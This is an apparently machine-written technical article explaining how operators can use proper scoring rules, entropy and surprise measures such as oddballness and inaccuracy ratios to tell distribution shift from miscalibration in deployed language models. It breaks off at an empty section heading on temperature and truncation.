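# Detecting distribution shift versus miscalibration in deployed language models using scoring rules

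## Probabilities, scoring rules, calibration and shift

A language model is a computer program that takes text and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. Companies use language models to answer customers, sort documents and carry out tasks, and in many of these uses a person or another program acts on how confident the model appears. A scoring rule is a formula that compares a probability with what happened and returns a penalty. Meteorologists first developed scoring rules to judge weather forecasts (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*), but the same formulas apply to probabilities from any source.

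An operator who tracks these penalties weekly will sometimes see them rise. One possible reason is distribution shift, meaning that the questions, the right answers or the system itself have changed since a period when performance was acceptable. Another is miscalibration, meaning that the model's probabilities do not match how often its answers are right. For example, answers given with 90% confidence might be right only 75% of the time. The two problems need different remedies, since rescaling probabilities can reduce overconfidence but cannot correct a support assistant that still quotes last year's refund policy.

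### Where the probabilities come from

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. For any input, it computes a number called a logit for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, giving positive numbers that sum to one. These numbers are the model's probability distribution over the next token. The software picks a token, commonly by a random draw from that distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation.

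The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 give 0.684. Long answers therefore get tiny probabilities, however good they are. To compare answers of different lengths, researchers often take the T-th root of the product, where T is the number of tokens, which gives about 0.88 here. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes this practice.

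The figure 0.684 is the chance that the model writes exactly those words, not the chance that the answer is right. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model asked for the capital of France. The model might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence, and the probability is split among these three strings. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because the entire answer is a single token (A, B, C or D), so its probability can serve directly as a confidence.

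For longer answers, an operator has to construct a separate probability of correctness. One method uses the token probabilities. For the mathematical problems in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), this requires choosing whether to count the tokens of the reasoning or those of the final answer, and how to combine them. Nakkiran and colleagues instead sample many answers to the same question, group them by meaning and use the share of the largest group as the confidence. *ConfTuner* (2025) prompts the model for an answer followed by a phrase such as "Confidence: 80%". The model's distribution over the tokens 0 to 100 at that point can also be studied.

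These numbers can differ. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated confidence statements, or the reverse, and that users see only the text. A report that a deployed model is calibrated means little unless it specifies which probability was checked.

### Scoring rules and strict propriety

Let p be the stated probability of an event such as "this answer is correct", and let y equal 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A scoring rule S(p, y) assigns the forecast a penalty, also called its inaccuracy, so lower is better. Some authors reverse the sign. For example, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) treats the score as a reward to maximise.

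Some natural-looking penalties encourage exaggerated confidence. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right and the penalty is the absolute difference between p and y. The average penalty is then 0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p, or 0.7 − 0.4p, which is lowest at p = 1. Reporting the true probability of 0.7 gives an average penalty of 0.42, while reporting 1 gives 0.30. This is the two-outcome case of the linear score, which Gneiting and Raftery reject for this defect despite its "intuitive appeal".

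A strictly proper rule has no such defect. If the true probability is q, the expected penalty for stating p is

q · S(p, 1) + (1 − q) · S(p, 0).

The rule is proper if p = q minimizes the expected penalty, and strictly proper if no other p does. Waghmare and Ziegel give the strict condition for outcomes of any kind as S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q), with equality only when the stated distribution P is the true distribution Q.

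Accuracy, which records only whether the most probable outcome occurred, is proper but not strictly proper, as Gneiting and Raftery show for what they call the zero-one score. A model that gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.51 receives the same score as one that gives the same answer 0.99, so an operator who tracks only accuracy cannot detect overconfidence.

Two strictly proper rules do most of the work in this field:

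- The logarithmic rule is S(p, y) = −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability that the forecast gave to the outcome that occurred. Its penalty also has the name surprisal.
- The Brier rule, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is S(p, y) = (p − y)² for a yes/no event.

Here is a single forecast of 0.9 under both, with natural logarithms:

| Rule | The event happens (y = 1) | The event does not happen (y = 0) |
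|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105 | −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.303 |
| Brier | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 | (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 |

Logarithmic and Brier penalties are not comparable in size, but only the logarithmic penalty can grow without limit. When an event forecast at 0.999 does not occur, the logarithmic penalty is about 6.9, while the Brier penalty is 0.998, just under its maximum of 1. A few confident mistakes can therefore dominate a logarithmic average. However, the logarithmic rule needs only the probability of the outcome that occurred, which is convenient when the outcome is one token from a very large vocabulary.

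Published Brier scores also come in two versions. The formula above counts the squared error for only one outcome, while Gneiting and Raftery sum the squared errors over all possible outcomes. For a yes/no event, this exactly doubles the scores, to 0.02 and 1.62 in the example. Waghmare and Ziegel also note that two strictly proper rules can rank the same pair of imperfect forecasters in opposite orders, even with unlimited data. Choosing a rule therefore means deciding which errors matter, and an operator does better to choose before looking at the results.

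### The penalty that a forecast implies for itself

A forecast of 0.9 already implies an average penalty. If the probability is right, the event happens nine times in ten, and the expected Brier penalty is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. The general case takes one line of algebra:

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

Under the logarithmic rule, the same average is −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), or about 0.325 for p = 0.9. This is the Shannon entropy, information theory's standard measure of how uncertain a distribution is. With more than two outcomes, it becomes the sum of −p log p over all of them. Waghmare and Ziegel use "entropy" more broadly, for the expected penalty under any scoring rule when outcomes follow the forecast distribution, so p(1 − p) is the entropy for the one-sided Brier rule.

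Both quantities are largest at p = 0.5, where they equal 0.25 and about 0.693, and both shrink to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. A confident model is one with low expected inaccuracy. An operator can compute expected inaccuracy without knowing the right answer, since it depends only on the probabilities.

The figure is a sensible benchmark because the scoring rule is strictly proper. Philosophers who study degrees of belief rely on the same property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) explains that, under a strictly proper measure, any coherent set of probabilities has a better expected score than every alternative when the expectation is calculated using those same probabilities. If the true probability is q and the forecast is p, the expected Brier penalty is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term is unavoidable uncertainty, and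 the second is the added penalty for getting the probability wrong. For the logarithmic rule, the first term is the entropy of the true distribution, and the second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

A single outcome provides little evidence of whether a model's penalties exceed what its own probabilities imply. A forecast of 0.9 has an expected logarithmic penalty of 0.325, but the actual penalty is 0.105 if the event happens and 2.303 if it doesn't. Only an average over many forecasts can reveal an excess, which is the basis for surprise measures.

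### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if, for every probability p, the event happens in a fraction p of the cases assigned that probability. The definition applies to groups of cases and does not require the forecaster to distinguish between individual cases.

In an illustrative example with invented numbers, a support assistant answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. One confidence system assigns 0.8 to every answer. It is perfectly calibrated but does not help decide which answers a human should check. A second system assigns 0.95 to 800 answers, of which 760 are right, and 0.20 to the other 200, of which 40 are right. It is also perfectly calibrated, and a reviewer can use it to find the 200 answers that contain most of the errors. The average Brier penalty is 0.16 for the first system and 0.07 for the second, and the average logarithmic penalty is 0.500 for the first and 0.259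 for the second. A strictly proper score therefore reflects both calibration and informativeness, and one can split it into parts that measure each.

Calibrated forecasts can still lack what statisticians call sharpness. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) define calibration as a joint property of forecasts and outcomes, and sharpness as the concentration of the forecasts alone. They showed the difference with a simulation. In each of 10,000 rounds, they picked a random centre for a bell curve and drew the outcome from that curve. An ideal forecaster saw the centre and stated the right curve. A "climatological" forecaster ignored it and always stated the same wide long-run distribution, like someone who forecasts every July day from the historical July record. A common calibration check takes the probability each forecast gave to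 values at or below the outcome, and tests whether these probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both forecasters passed this check, as did two others whose individual forecasts were biased.

The way language models are trained gives some reason to expect calibration. Developers train the initial, or base, model by minimising the logarithmic penalty on very large amounts of text. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that this training should find simple corrections for miscalibration. For example, if a model were right only 60% of the time when its confidence was 70%, lowering its confidence in those cases would reduce the penalty. The argument is partly proof and partly conjecture, but it is consistent with their experiments on models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters and four question sets. Base models giving short or one-sentence answers were reliably calibrated about the meaning of those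 answers. Base models that wrote out their reasoning first were not reliably calibrated, and neither were models that had gone through instruction tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

Most deployed assistants have gone through such later training, so an operator should probably not assume that a model is well calibrated when first deployed. Developers' public reports offer little help. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed those for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. They describe the review as an illustration rather than a full survey.

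### Four kinds of change

Suppose a firm that sells kitchen appliances runs a support assistant that answers questions and estimates the probability that each message reports a faulty product. Let x be the message and y the correct output. Four things can change.

*Input shift*, or covariate shift, is a change in the distribution of x while the distribution of y given x stays fixed. For example, the firm starts selling internet-connected ovens, and questions about wireless pairing grow from almost nothing to a third of the traffic. The right answer to each question stays the same.

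*Conditional shift*, or concept shift, is a change in the correct y for a given x. If the firm shortens its return period from 30 days to 14, the old answer becomes wrong, but customers still ask about returns in the same words, so the change can't be detected from the incoming text.

*Label shift* is a change in how often each y occurs, while the messages for each y keep the same distribution. Suppose a bad batch of kettles raises the share of fault reports from 5% to 30%, and the phrase "won't turn on" appears in 60% of fault reports and 5% of other messages. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a message with that phrase is a fault report rises from 0.39 to 0.84. A model that learned to output 0.39 for these messages and still does so is now far too low. Label shift therefore usually changes both the mix of inputs and the probability of each y given the input.

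*Model change* is a change inside the system, such as when the vendor replaces the weights (the numbers learned in training) or an engineer edits the standing instructions that precede every conversation. The same message then receives different probabilities, while the customers and the correct answers stay the same.

Real events often combine these. A product launch can bring new questions, new policies and a new prompt in the same week.

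### How shift and miscalibration relate

Shift is an event in the world or in the system. Miscalibration is a property of a set of probabilities relative to particular data, and Nakkiran and colleagues stress that their definition "depends crucially on the distribution". A model can be miscalibrated without any shift, because nobody corrected its overconfidence. Shift can also cause miscalibration in a model that was previously calibrated.

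In the appliance firm example, suppose two thirds of the questions are easy ones about billing, which the assistant gets right 90% of the time, and one third are hard technical ones, which it gets right 60% of the time. It is right 80% of the time overall and gives every answer a probability of 0.8, so it is calibrated. When the ovens arrive, the proportions reverse and accuracy falls to 70%. The assistant still gives every answer a probability of 0.8, so it is now overconfident by ten points, although neither its weights nor the correct answer to any question has changed. Its average Brier penalty rises from 0.16 to 0.22, while the penalty implied by its own probabilities stays at 0.16.

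In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Moore (2026) tested commercially available models on varied tasks and found that they were overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest. For models like these, a change in the mix of easy and hard questions is enough to change overall calibration.

A better assistant would state 0.9 on the easy questions and 0.6 on the hard ones, and it would stay perfectly calibrated under the same input shift. Its average Brier penalty would still rise from 0.14 to 0.19, because the new questions are harder to be sure about, but this time the implied penalty would rise by the same amount. Gneiting and Raftery warn that weather forecasting scores from different sets of situations mix how predictable the situations were with how well the forecaster did. Meteorologists often rescale the score against a simple reference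 forecast to adjust for this, but the resulting "skill scores" are generally no longer proper.

So a higher penalty can accompany a shift without miscalibration, miscalibration without a shift, or a shift that caused miscalibration. An operator has to work out which of these happened from the recorded probabilities, outcomes and penalties, and know what else to measure when these fit more than one explanation.

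## Measuring surprise as unexpected inaccuracy

In a raffle with 1,000 tickets and one prize, each ticket has a 0.001 probability of winning, so the surprisal of the result is always ln 1,000, or about 6.9. An alarm that responded to low probability alone would go off at every such raffle, even though the result gives no reason to suspect the raffle, because some ticket had to win.

Language models constantly give low probabilities to tokens that aren't surprising. *Oddballness* (Graliński, Staruch and Jurkiewicz, 2025) gives the example "I was born in ___, a small village". A good model spreads its probability over many village names, so each name has a low probability. In "New ___ City", nearly all the probability belongs to "York", and any other word is probably a mistake. A token with a probability of 0.01 is therefore ordinary in the first gap but suspicious in the second, so a useful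 measure of surprise has to account for the whole distribution.

### Actual and expected inaccuracy

In *Surprise, Inaccuracy and Explanation*, Tomoji Shogenji (2018) identifies unexpected inaccuracy as the reason for surprise. An outcome is surprising when the forecast turns out to be less accurate than the forecast itself implied. Shogenji adds that a surprising outcome calls for an explanation, and that a good explanation ends the surprise. The measure doesn't specify what the explanation should contain, so an operator can use it to detect that something needs explaining, but not to tell whether the explanation is distribution shift, miscalibration or something else.

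The raffle is unsurprising on this account because the forecast is equally inaccurate whoever wins. The actual and expected penalties are both 6.9 under the logarithmic rule, and both 0.999 under the Brier rule summed over all tickets.

Some outcomes have an order, and a forecast can then miss narrowly or badly. Shogenji scores these with the ranked probability score. Let F(k) be the probability that the forecast gives to outcomes up to and including k. If the outcome is y, the penalty is the sum over all k of

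(F(k) − 1)² for k at or above y, and F(k)² for k below y.

Probability placed far from the outcome adds to more of these terms than probability placed nearby, so it costs more.

Shogenji applies the score to coin tosses. Four heads in four tosses of a fair coin seem more remarkable than 53 heads in 100, but the probabilities are almost the same, at 0.063 and 0.067. To compare penalties, he instead uses five heads in five tosses, which has nearly the same ranked penalty as 53 in 100. With five tosses, the values of F from zero to four heads are 1/32, 6/32, 16/32, 26/32 and 31/32. The penalty for five heads is the sum of their squares, 1.88. The expected penalty is the sum of F(k)(1 − F(k)), which is 0.62. The same calculation gives the other rows below.

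| Result | Probability | Actual penalty | Expected penalty | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 heads in 5 | 0.031 | 1.88 | 0.62 | 1.27 | 3.06 |
| 53 heads in 100 | 0.067 | 1.86 | 2.82 | −0.96 | 0.66 |
| 50 heads in 100 | 0.080 | 1.16 | 2.82 | −1.66 | 0.41 |

Five heads in five tosses is about three times as inaccurate as the forecast implied, while 53 heads in 100 is closer to the forecast than expected. The last row shows the best possible result for 100 tosses. Shogenji says that an exact match like this can also look suspicious, partly because someone might have manipulated the result.

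The ranked score only makes sense if the order of the outcomes is meaningful. Raffle numbers only identify tickets, so scoring the raffle with the ranked rule would give ticket 1 a ratio of about 2 and ticket 500 a ratio of about 0.5 for no good reason. The same would happen with token IDs.

### Ratio or difference

Shogenji divides actual inaccuracy by expected inaccuracy, whereas an operator might subtract one from the other. He uses a ratio because inaccuracy has a natural zero, reached when the forecast gives all its probability to the outcome that occurred, so one penalty can meaningfully be called three times another. He adds that inaccuracy has no finite upper bound, but this point is weaker because the Brier penalty cannot exceed 2, even in the version that sums over all outcomes.

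The ratio also has the practical advantage of staying the same when the operator changes the base of the logarithm or switches between the two versions of the Brier score, unlike the excess inaccuracy. If the model's probabilities are right, the excess inaccuracy averages 0 and the ratio averages 1.

For yes/no forecasts, a little algebra shows what the difference detects. Suppose the model states p and the true probability is q. The average excess inaccuracy is then

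(p − q)(2p − 1) under the one-sided Brier rule, and

(p − q) · ln(p / (1 − p)) under the logarithmic rule.

After the new ovens arrived, the appliance firm's assistant had p = 0.8 and q = 0.7, so its average Brier excess was 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. When p is above 0.5, a positive average means overconfidence and a negative one means underconfidence. However, the excess is zero at p = 0.5 whatever q is, and overconfidence on one group of questions can cancel underconfidence on another.

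A model that always stated 0.5 would never have any excess, even though its forecasts would be useless. The original penalty is strictly proper, but the excess and the ratio are not. An operator can use the excess or the ratio to raise an alarm, but should compare models by the original penalty.

The ratio has a more serious problem when the model is confident, because expected inaccuracy is then close to zero. The next table shows what happens when a yes/no forecast turns out wrong.

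| Stated probability | Logarithmic difference | Logarithmic ratio | Brier difference | Brier ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.98 | 7.1 | 0.72 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 4.55 | 82 | 0.97 | 99 |
| 0.999 | 6.90 | 874 | 1.00 | 999 |

The Brier difference rises by less than half from the first row to the last, while the Brier ratio rises more than a hundredfold. If the software rounds a probability to exactly 1, the expected inaccuracy is zero and the ratio is undefined.

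The way an operator combines results across answers can greatly change the Brier ratio, which is the actual penalty divided by the expected penalty. Consider an invented batch of 1,000 answers, half with a stated probability of 0.7 and half with 0.999. In the first half, 150 are wrong, exactly as expected. In the second half, two are wrong, when the expected number is 0.5. Computing a ratio for each answer and averaging them gives 2.5, which looks alarming. Dividing the sum of the actual penalties by the sum of the expected penalties gives 1.01. Even with perfectly calibrated probabilities, two or more errors in the second half would happen by luck in about 9% of such batches.

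The ratio of totals is therefore the safer summary for a batch, but a real fault among the most confident answers barely changes it, because those answers contribute so little expected inaccuracy. An operator who cares about confident errors can compute separate totals for those answers.

### Weaver's index and oddballness

Two other measures skip the penalty and compare probabilities directly. The older one is the surprise index that Warren Weaver proposed in 1948 to separate rare events from surprising ones. As Williamson, Almond and Mislevy (2013), in *Model Criticism of Bayesian Networks with Latent Variables*, explain, an event is surprising in Weaver's sense if its probability is small compared with those of the other possible outcomes. The index for outcome i is

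(p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²) / pᵢ.

If the forecast is right, the numerator is the average probability of the outcome that occurs. An index above 1 means the outcome was less probable than that average. In the raffle, the index is exactly 1.

Graliński and colleagues designed oddballness for language models. They began with conditions that such a measure should satisfy. It should run from 0 to 1, give an impossible event 1 and the most likely outcome 0, and treat equally probable outcomes equally. A less likely outcome should never be less odd than a more likely one, and small changes in the probabilities should cause only small changes in the measure. Their formula adds up how far the probability of each more likely outcome exceeds that of the outcome that occurred:

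oddballness of i = the sum over all j of max(0, pⱼ − pᵢ).

They illustrate oddballness with a distribution over three tokens with probabilities of 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05. If the second token occurs, only the first was more likely, so the oddballness is 0.7 − 0.25 = 0.45. If the third occurs, both of the others were more likely, so the oddballness is (0.7 − 0.05) + (0.25 − 0.05) = 0.85. All five measures for this distribution appear below, calculated with natural logarithms. Its entropy is 0.746.

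| Measure | Token with 0.7 | Token with 0.25 | Token with 0.05 | Any raffle ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | 0.36 | 1.39 | 3.00 | 6.91 |
| Excess inaccuracy (logarithmic) | −0.39 | 0.64 | 2.25 | 0 |
| Inaccuracy ratio (logarithmic) | 0.48 | 1.86 | 4.02 | 1 |
| Weaver's index | 0.79 | 2.22 | 11.1 | 1 |
| Oddballness | 0 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0 |

Within one distribution, all five measures rank the tokens in the same order. They differ when an operator compares outcomes from different distributions, and the distribution changes at every step of a text. The raffle ticket has by far the highest surprisal in the table, but its scores on the other four measures are unremarkable.

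The measures also behave differently when averaged. If the forecast is right, the average of Weaver's index is the number of possible outcomes multiplied by the sum of the squared probabilities. This is 1.67 for the three tokens, but it can reach tens of thousands for a confident model with a vocabulary of that size, because extremely rare tokens get enormous values, so a raw average is hard to interpret. Oddballness avoids this problem because it cannot exceed 1, but that limit also makes rare tokens hard to tell apart. When one token has nearly all the probability, tokens with probabilities of one in a thousand and one in a billion both score close to 1. Oddballness also gives the most likely token 0 whether its probability was 0.3 or 0.99, so it can't be used to detect that a model is too cautious.

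### Experiments with these measures

Williamson and colleagues tested whether Weaver's index could find faults in a probabilistic model from outcomes alone, a problem similar to the one an operator faces. They simulated an examination in which doctors treat five patients and the results depend on hidden abilities such as treatment planning. They generated 1,000 sets of results from the correct model, then scored them with faulty models. For example, one model lacked an ability, and another had moderately wrong probabilities for one ability. Each model predicted the result for one patient from the results for the other four.

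To decide whether an average index was abnormal, they generated data from the faulty model, resampled the data 1,000 times and took the central 95% of the averages as the normal range. Unlike a comparison with expected inaccuracy alone, this also shows how much the average varies by chance when the model is right.

When the model lacked the treatment-planning ability, the overall averages of both Weaver's index and the ranked probability score left the normal range in samples of 100 or more. The wrong probabilities were harder to detect. Weaver's index missed them even with 1,000 simulated doctors, while the ranked score detected them for one patient in samples of 500 and 1,000. With treatment planning missing, the ranked score was also abnormal for a patient whose treatment did not depend on that ability, because the model had used badly modelled patients to predict this one. Williamson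 and colleagues also tried the ordinary Brier and logarithmic scores but rejected them because of false alarms. They used a single family of small models, so the measures may rank differently with other models.

Graliński and colleagues used real language models to test whether oddballness could find grammatical errors in essays by learners of English, without training on examples of errors. The program flags a word when its probability is below a threshold or when its oddballness is above a threshold. They tuned each threshold on separate data to maximise the F0.5 score, which combines the share of flagged words that are real errors with the share of errors found, and gives the first more weight. The test results, on a scale from 0 to 100, were as follows.

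| Language model | Low probability | Oddballness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 37.74 | 39.19 |
| GPT2-XL | 38.86 | 40.52 |
| Yi-6b | 37.35 | 39.83 |
| Mistral 7B | 36.86 | 38.00 |
| RoBERTa Base | 33.62 | 34.86 |
| RoBERTa Large | 33.39 | 35.78 |
| GPT2-XL and RoBERTa Large together | 39.31 | 43.15 |

Oddballness did better than simple probability with every model, usually by one to two and a half points. It also scored higher on all six datasets of a multilingual test with Mistral 7B, and the gains were larger in some languages. The score rose from 41.87 to 46.58 in Czech and from 31.32 to 36.67 in German. A third method, which flags any token outside the model's K most likely ones, did worse than simple probability in every language.

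A 2021 system trained on labelled errors scored 72.93, almost 30 points above the combined models' 43.15, which only slightly exceeds the 41.10 of a 2016 system trained for the task. Evidently, much of what makes a word ungrammatical can't be detected from how unexpected it is under the model. The larger Mistral 7B even did worse than GPT2-small. Graliński and colleagues suggest this may be because language models flag correct words that merely sound unidiomatic.

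The thresholds may matter more to an operator than the scores. In the multilingual test, the best probability threshold ranged from 0.00006 to 0.003, a fiftyfold difference, while the best oddballness threshold stayed between 0.78 and 0.94. An oddballness threshold set on one kind of text is therefore more likely to work on another than a probability threshold is. The experiments did not include excess surprisal or the inaccuracy ratio, so they do not show that oddballness is the best correction. They also concern odd words, so the results may not apply to an assistant's wrong answers, which can be written in ordinary words.

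### Surprise at a prediction and surprise as a change of belief

Neuroscientists face a similar choice because they want to know which kind of surprise the brain responds to. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) sorts 18 mathematical definitions of surprise into four categories by what they measure. Prediction surprise is a mismatch between a prediction and an observation. Change-point detection surprise is the probability that the environment has changed. Confidence-corrected surprise explicitly accounts for confidence, and information gain surprise measures how much an observation changes a belief.

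Surprisal, Weaver's index and oddballness fit the first category. Excess inaccuracy and the inaccuracy ratio also start from a failed prediction, but they adjust for how confident the forecast was, so they partly resemble the third. None of the five gives the probability that the environment has changed, which an operator worried about distribution shift would most like to know. In the framework of Modirshanechi and colleagues, the observer believes from the start that abrupt changes can happen, with some probability at each step. To calculate change-point surprise, an operator needs a similar model of how often changes occur and what they look like, in addition to the language model's probabilities.

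Roche and Shogenji, in *Information and Inaccuracy*, interpret mutual information, a standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another, as a reduction in expected inaccuracy. A related measure for language models comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which studies answers that express confidence in words such as "probably". Because readers take such words to mean different probabilities, the paper represents their readings by a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with parameters α and β. Its mean, α/(α + β), is the average reading, and its concentration, α + β, is higher when readers agree more closely.

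Once the right answer is known, the model's result counts as one observation and updates the distribution, raising α by 1 if the model was right and β by 1 if it was wrong. *Faithfulness Divergence* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the updated distribution from the original one, multiplied by the concentration. For example, with α = 8 and β = 2, readers take the model to be about 80% confident, and the Faithfulness Divergence is 0.12 if the model was right and 1.80 if it was wrong.

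The multiplication is there because one observation hardly changes the distribution when readers agree closely, so the Kullback–Leibler divergence alone would be small even for a firmly expressed mistake. The formulas give the following values for a wrong answer with a mean confidence of 0.8.

| Concentration | Kullback–Leibler divergence | Faithfulness Divergence | Expected Brier penalty | Expected logarithmic penalty |
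|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.898 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 4.71 |
| 10 | 0.180 | 1.80 | 0.65 | 1.83 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 1.98 | 0.64 | 1.63 |

The "expected" penalties here are averages over readers for the known outcome, so "expected" has a different meaning than in "expected inaccuracy". Only Faithfulness Divergence rises as readers agree more about the mistaken confidence.

Yeh and colleagues compared the measures on four groups of answers. In their preferred order, from most to least surprising, the groups were confident wrong answers with high agreement, unconfident right answers with high agreement, confident wrong answers with low agreement, and unconfident right answers with low agreement. Faithfulness Divergence followed this order, with averages of 2.93, 0.55, 0.49 and 0.39. The expected Brier penalties (0.68, 0.35, 0.56 and 0.44) and the expected logarithmic penalties (2.05, 0.95, 3.83 and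 1.72) did not follow it.

This is weak evidence that the new measure is better, because the preferred order comes from the same idea as the measure. That order places right answers with a mean confidence of 0.45 as more surprising than wrong answers with a mean confidence of 0.66. Someone who mainly wants to find errors could reasonably prefer the Brier order, which puts both groups of wrong answers first.

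Faithfulness Divergence is also closely related to Shogenji's ratio. As the concentration grows, the divergence approaches half the Brier inaccuracy ratio, so it is similarly unstable when confidence is close to 1. This limit follows from the formula for the beta distribution. The divergence also rewards hedging. If answers are right 90% of the time and readers agree closely, its average is lowest when the wording conveys a confidence of about 75%. A fall in the divergence could therefore mean that a model has become better calibrated or that it has become too cautious, so an operator would also need to check calibration.

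### Describing the outcome and deciding what matters

All of these calculations depend on how we describe the outcome. In *guess again*, a commenter on the forum LessWrong suggested that surprise might be the difference between expected and actual score, then wondered why ten heads in a row from a fair coin would be surprising. If we score each toss separately, every result has a penalty of ln 2, exactly as expected, so the total excess is zero for every possible sequence. If we instead score the number of heads with the ranked rule, the penalty for ten heads in ten tosses is about 4.7 times the expected penalty.

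Philosophers have argued about a longer run, the 92 heads in a row in Tom Stoppard's play *Rosencrantz and Guildenstern Are Dead*. Smith (2017), in *Why throwing 92 heads in a row is not surprising*, relies on the principle that if two independent events are each unsurprising, so is their combination. Baras and Na'aman, in *What Makes Something Surprising?*, reject the principle, partly because a combination can matter when its parts do not.

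An operator can run into the same problem. Suppose the appliance firm's model gives 92 messages in a row a probability of 0.5 of being a fault report, and all 92 are. The excess inaccuracy is zero for every message, but the number of fault reports is far higher than the model's probabilities imply. An operator has to decide in advance which counts and groupings to monitor, since scores for individual messages will not reveal every pattern.

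Baras and Na'aman also argue that surprise is fitting only if a fact is both unexpected and significant to the person, so inaccuracy or improbability alone is not enough. In one of their examples, a couple wins $533 million in a lottery at odds of 292 million to one. The couple's friends have reason to be surprised, but a stranger does not, since somebody was likely to win. A stranger would have reason to be surprised if Nostradamus had predicted the winners' name and the sum, because this would cast doubt on what people believe about human abilities. Significance can thus be personal or epistemic, and Baras and Na'aman add moral and aesthetic kinds.

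They also make significance comparative. If someone holds most of the tickets in a lottery, it is significant that one of those tickets wins, but not which one. For a language model, the equivalent might be a choice among several equally good wordings. The exact wording is unexpected, but an alarm about it would waste the operator's time.

Baras and Na'aman ask whether Shogenji's account is about what causes surprise or what justifies it. An alarm needs justification, and on their view a statistical measure provides only part of it. The same excess inaccuracy might be trivial in questions about recipes and urgent in questions about gas leaks. The probabilities don't distinguish these cases, so the operator has to judge how much the inaccuracy matters.

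The way the operator weights errors by significance affects whether the scoring rule stays proper. Suppose the firm triples the Brier penalty whenever an answer is wrong, because wrong answers are costly. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the stated probability with the lowest expected penalty is 0.7 / (0.7 + 3 × 0.3), or about 0.44. The weighted rule is no longer proper, because an honest forecast of 0.7 has a higher expected penalty than a forecast of 0.44. If the firm instead triples every penalty for questions about gas leaks, whether the answer is right or wrong, the best forecast is still 0.7. Weights that depend only on the question keep the rule proper, so the operator can use them to account for significance, or can lower the alarm threshold for the questions that matter most.

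## What a deployed language model can be scored on

A scoring rule computes a penalty from a forecast and an outcome. Weather forecasters can observe the outcome a day later, but a deployed language model makes a forecast at every token, and its operator has to decide what counts as the outcome. That choice changes what a high penalty means. The outcome can be the text a user sends, the text the model produces, or a later verdict on whether an answer was right.

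### User text, sampled output and verdicts

When a model reads a message, it computes a probability distribution for each next token, just as it does when it writes. Software can look up the probability of each token the customer typed and add up the surprisal. This takes at most one pass of the model over the message, and the result is available before the assistant replies. High surprisal shows that the model predicted the message badly, but it may still answer well, for example if the customer is asking for a simple refund in unfamiliar slang.

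Scoring the model's own output takes even less computation. The software has already calculated the distribution from which it picks each token, so it only has to store the token's probability and the distribution's entropy.

Getting a verdict on whether an answer was right takes more work. Suppose the appliance firm's assistant tells a customer, with 0.8 confidence, that descaling will fix a noisy kettle. The operator can score the 0.8 only after someone finds out whether descaling worked. An automatic grader might check the advice against a manual within seconds, while a technician's report might take weeks. Many answers never get a verdict, and those that do may be unrepresentative, since customers are probably more likely to complain about bad advice than to confirm good advice.

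| Outcome | What the operator computes | Extra cost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | Surprisal of the tokens the user typed | At most one pass of the model | None |
| Model's own output | Surprisal of the tokens the model sampled | Storage of the probabilities | None |
| Verdict on an answer | Penalty for the stated confidence | A confidence estimate and a grader | Seconds to weeks |

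### The limit of self-scoring

Scoring the model's own output is tempting because it costs almost nothing, but it cannot show that the model's probabilities are wrong. Suppose the model gives the distribution p and the software draws the outcome y from p. The average penalty is then

the sum over all y of p(y) · S(p, y),

which is the definition of expected inaccuracy. The average excess inaccuracy is therefore zero. The true distribution does not appear in the calculation, so the result is the same however wrong p is, and it holds for every scoring rule.

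For example, the firm has shortened its return period to 14 days, but the assistant still gives "30" a probability of 0.9 and "14" a probability of 0.1. The entropy of this forecast is 0.325. The assistant writes "30" nine times in ten, with an excess surprisal of −0.22, and "14" one time in ten, with an excess of 1.98. The average excess across its replies is zero, although 90% of them are wrong. If the operator scored the same forecast against the correct answer, the excess would be 1.98 every time.

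The result also holds for long texts, where each token depends on all the earlier ones. Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024) prove in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* that the average surprisal of a long text drawn from a model converges to the average entropy of the distributions its tokens were drawn from. They tested this with GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, drawing each token from the 100 most likely ones after rescaling their probabilities to sum to one. The average surprisal consistently stayed within two standard deviations of the average entropy. The two averages matched even when very long outputs were ungrammatical and repetitive.

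### Temperature and truncation

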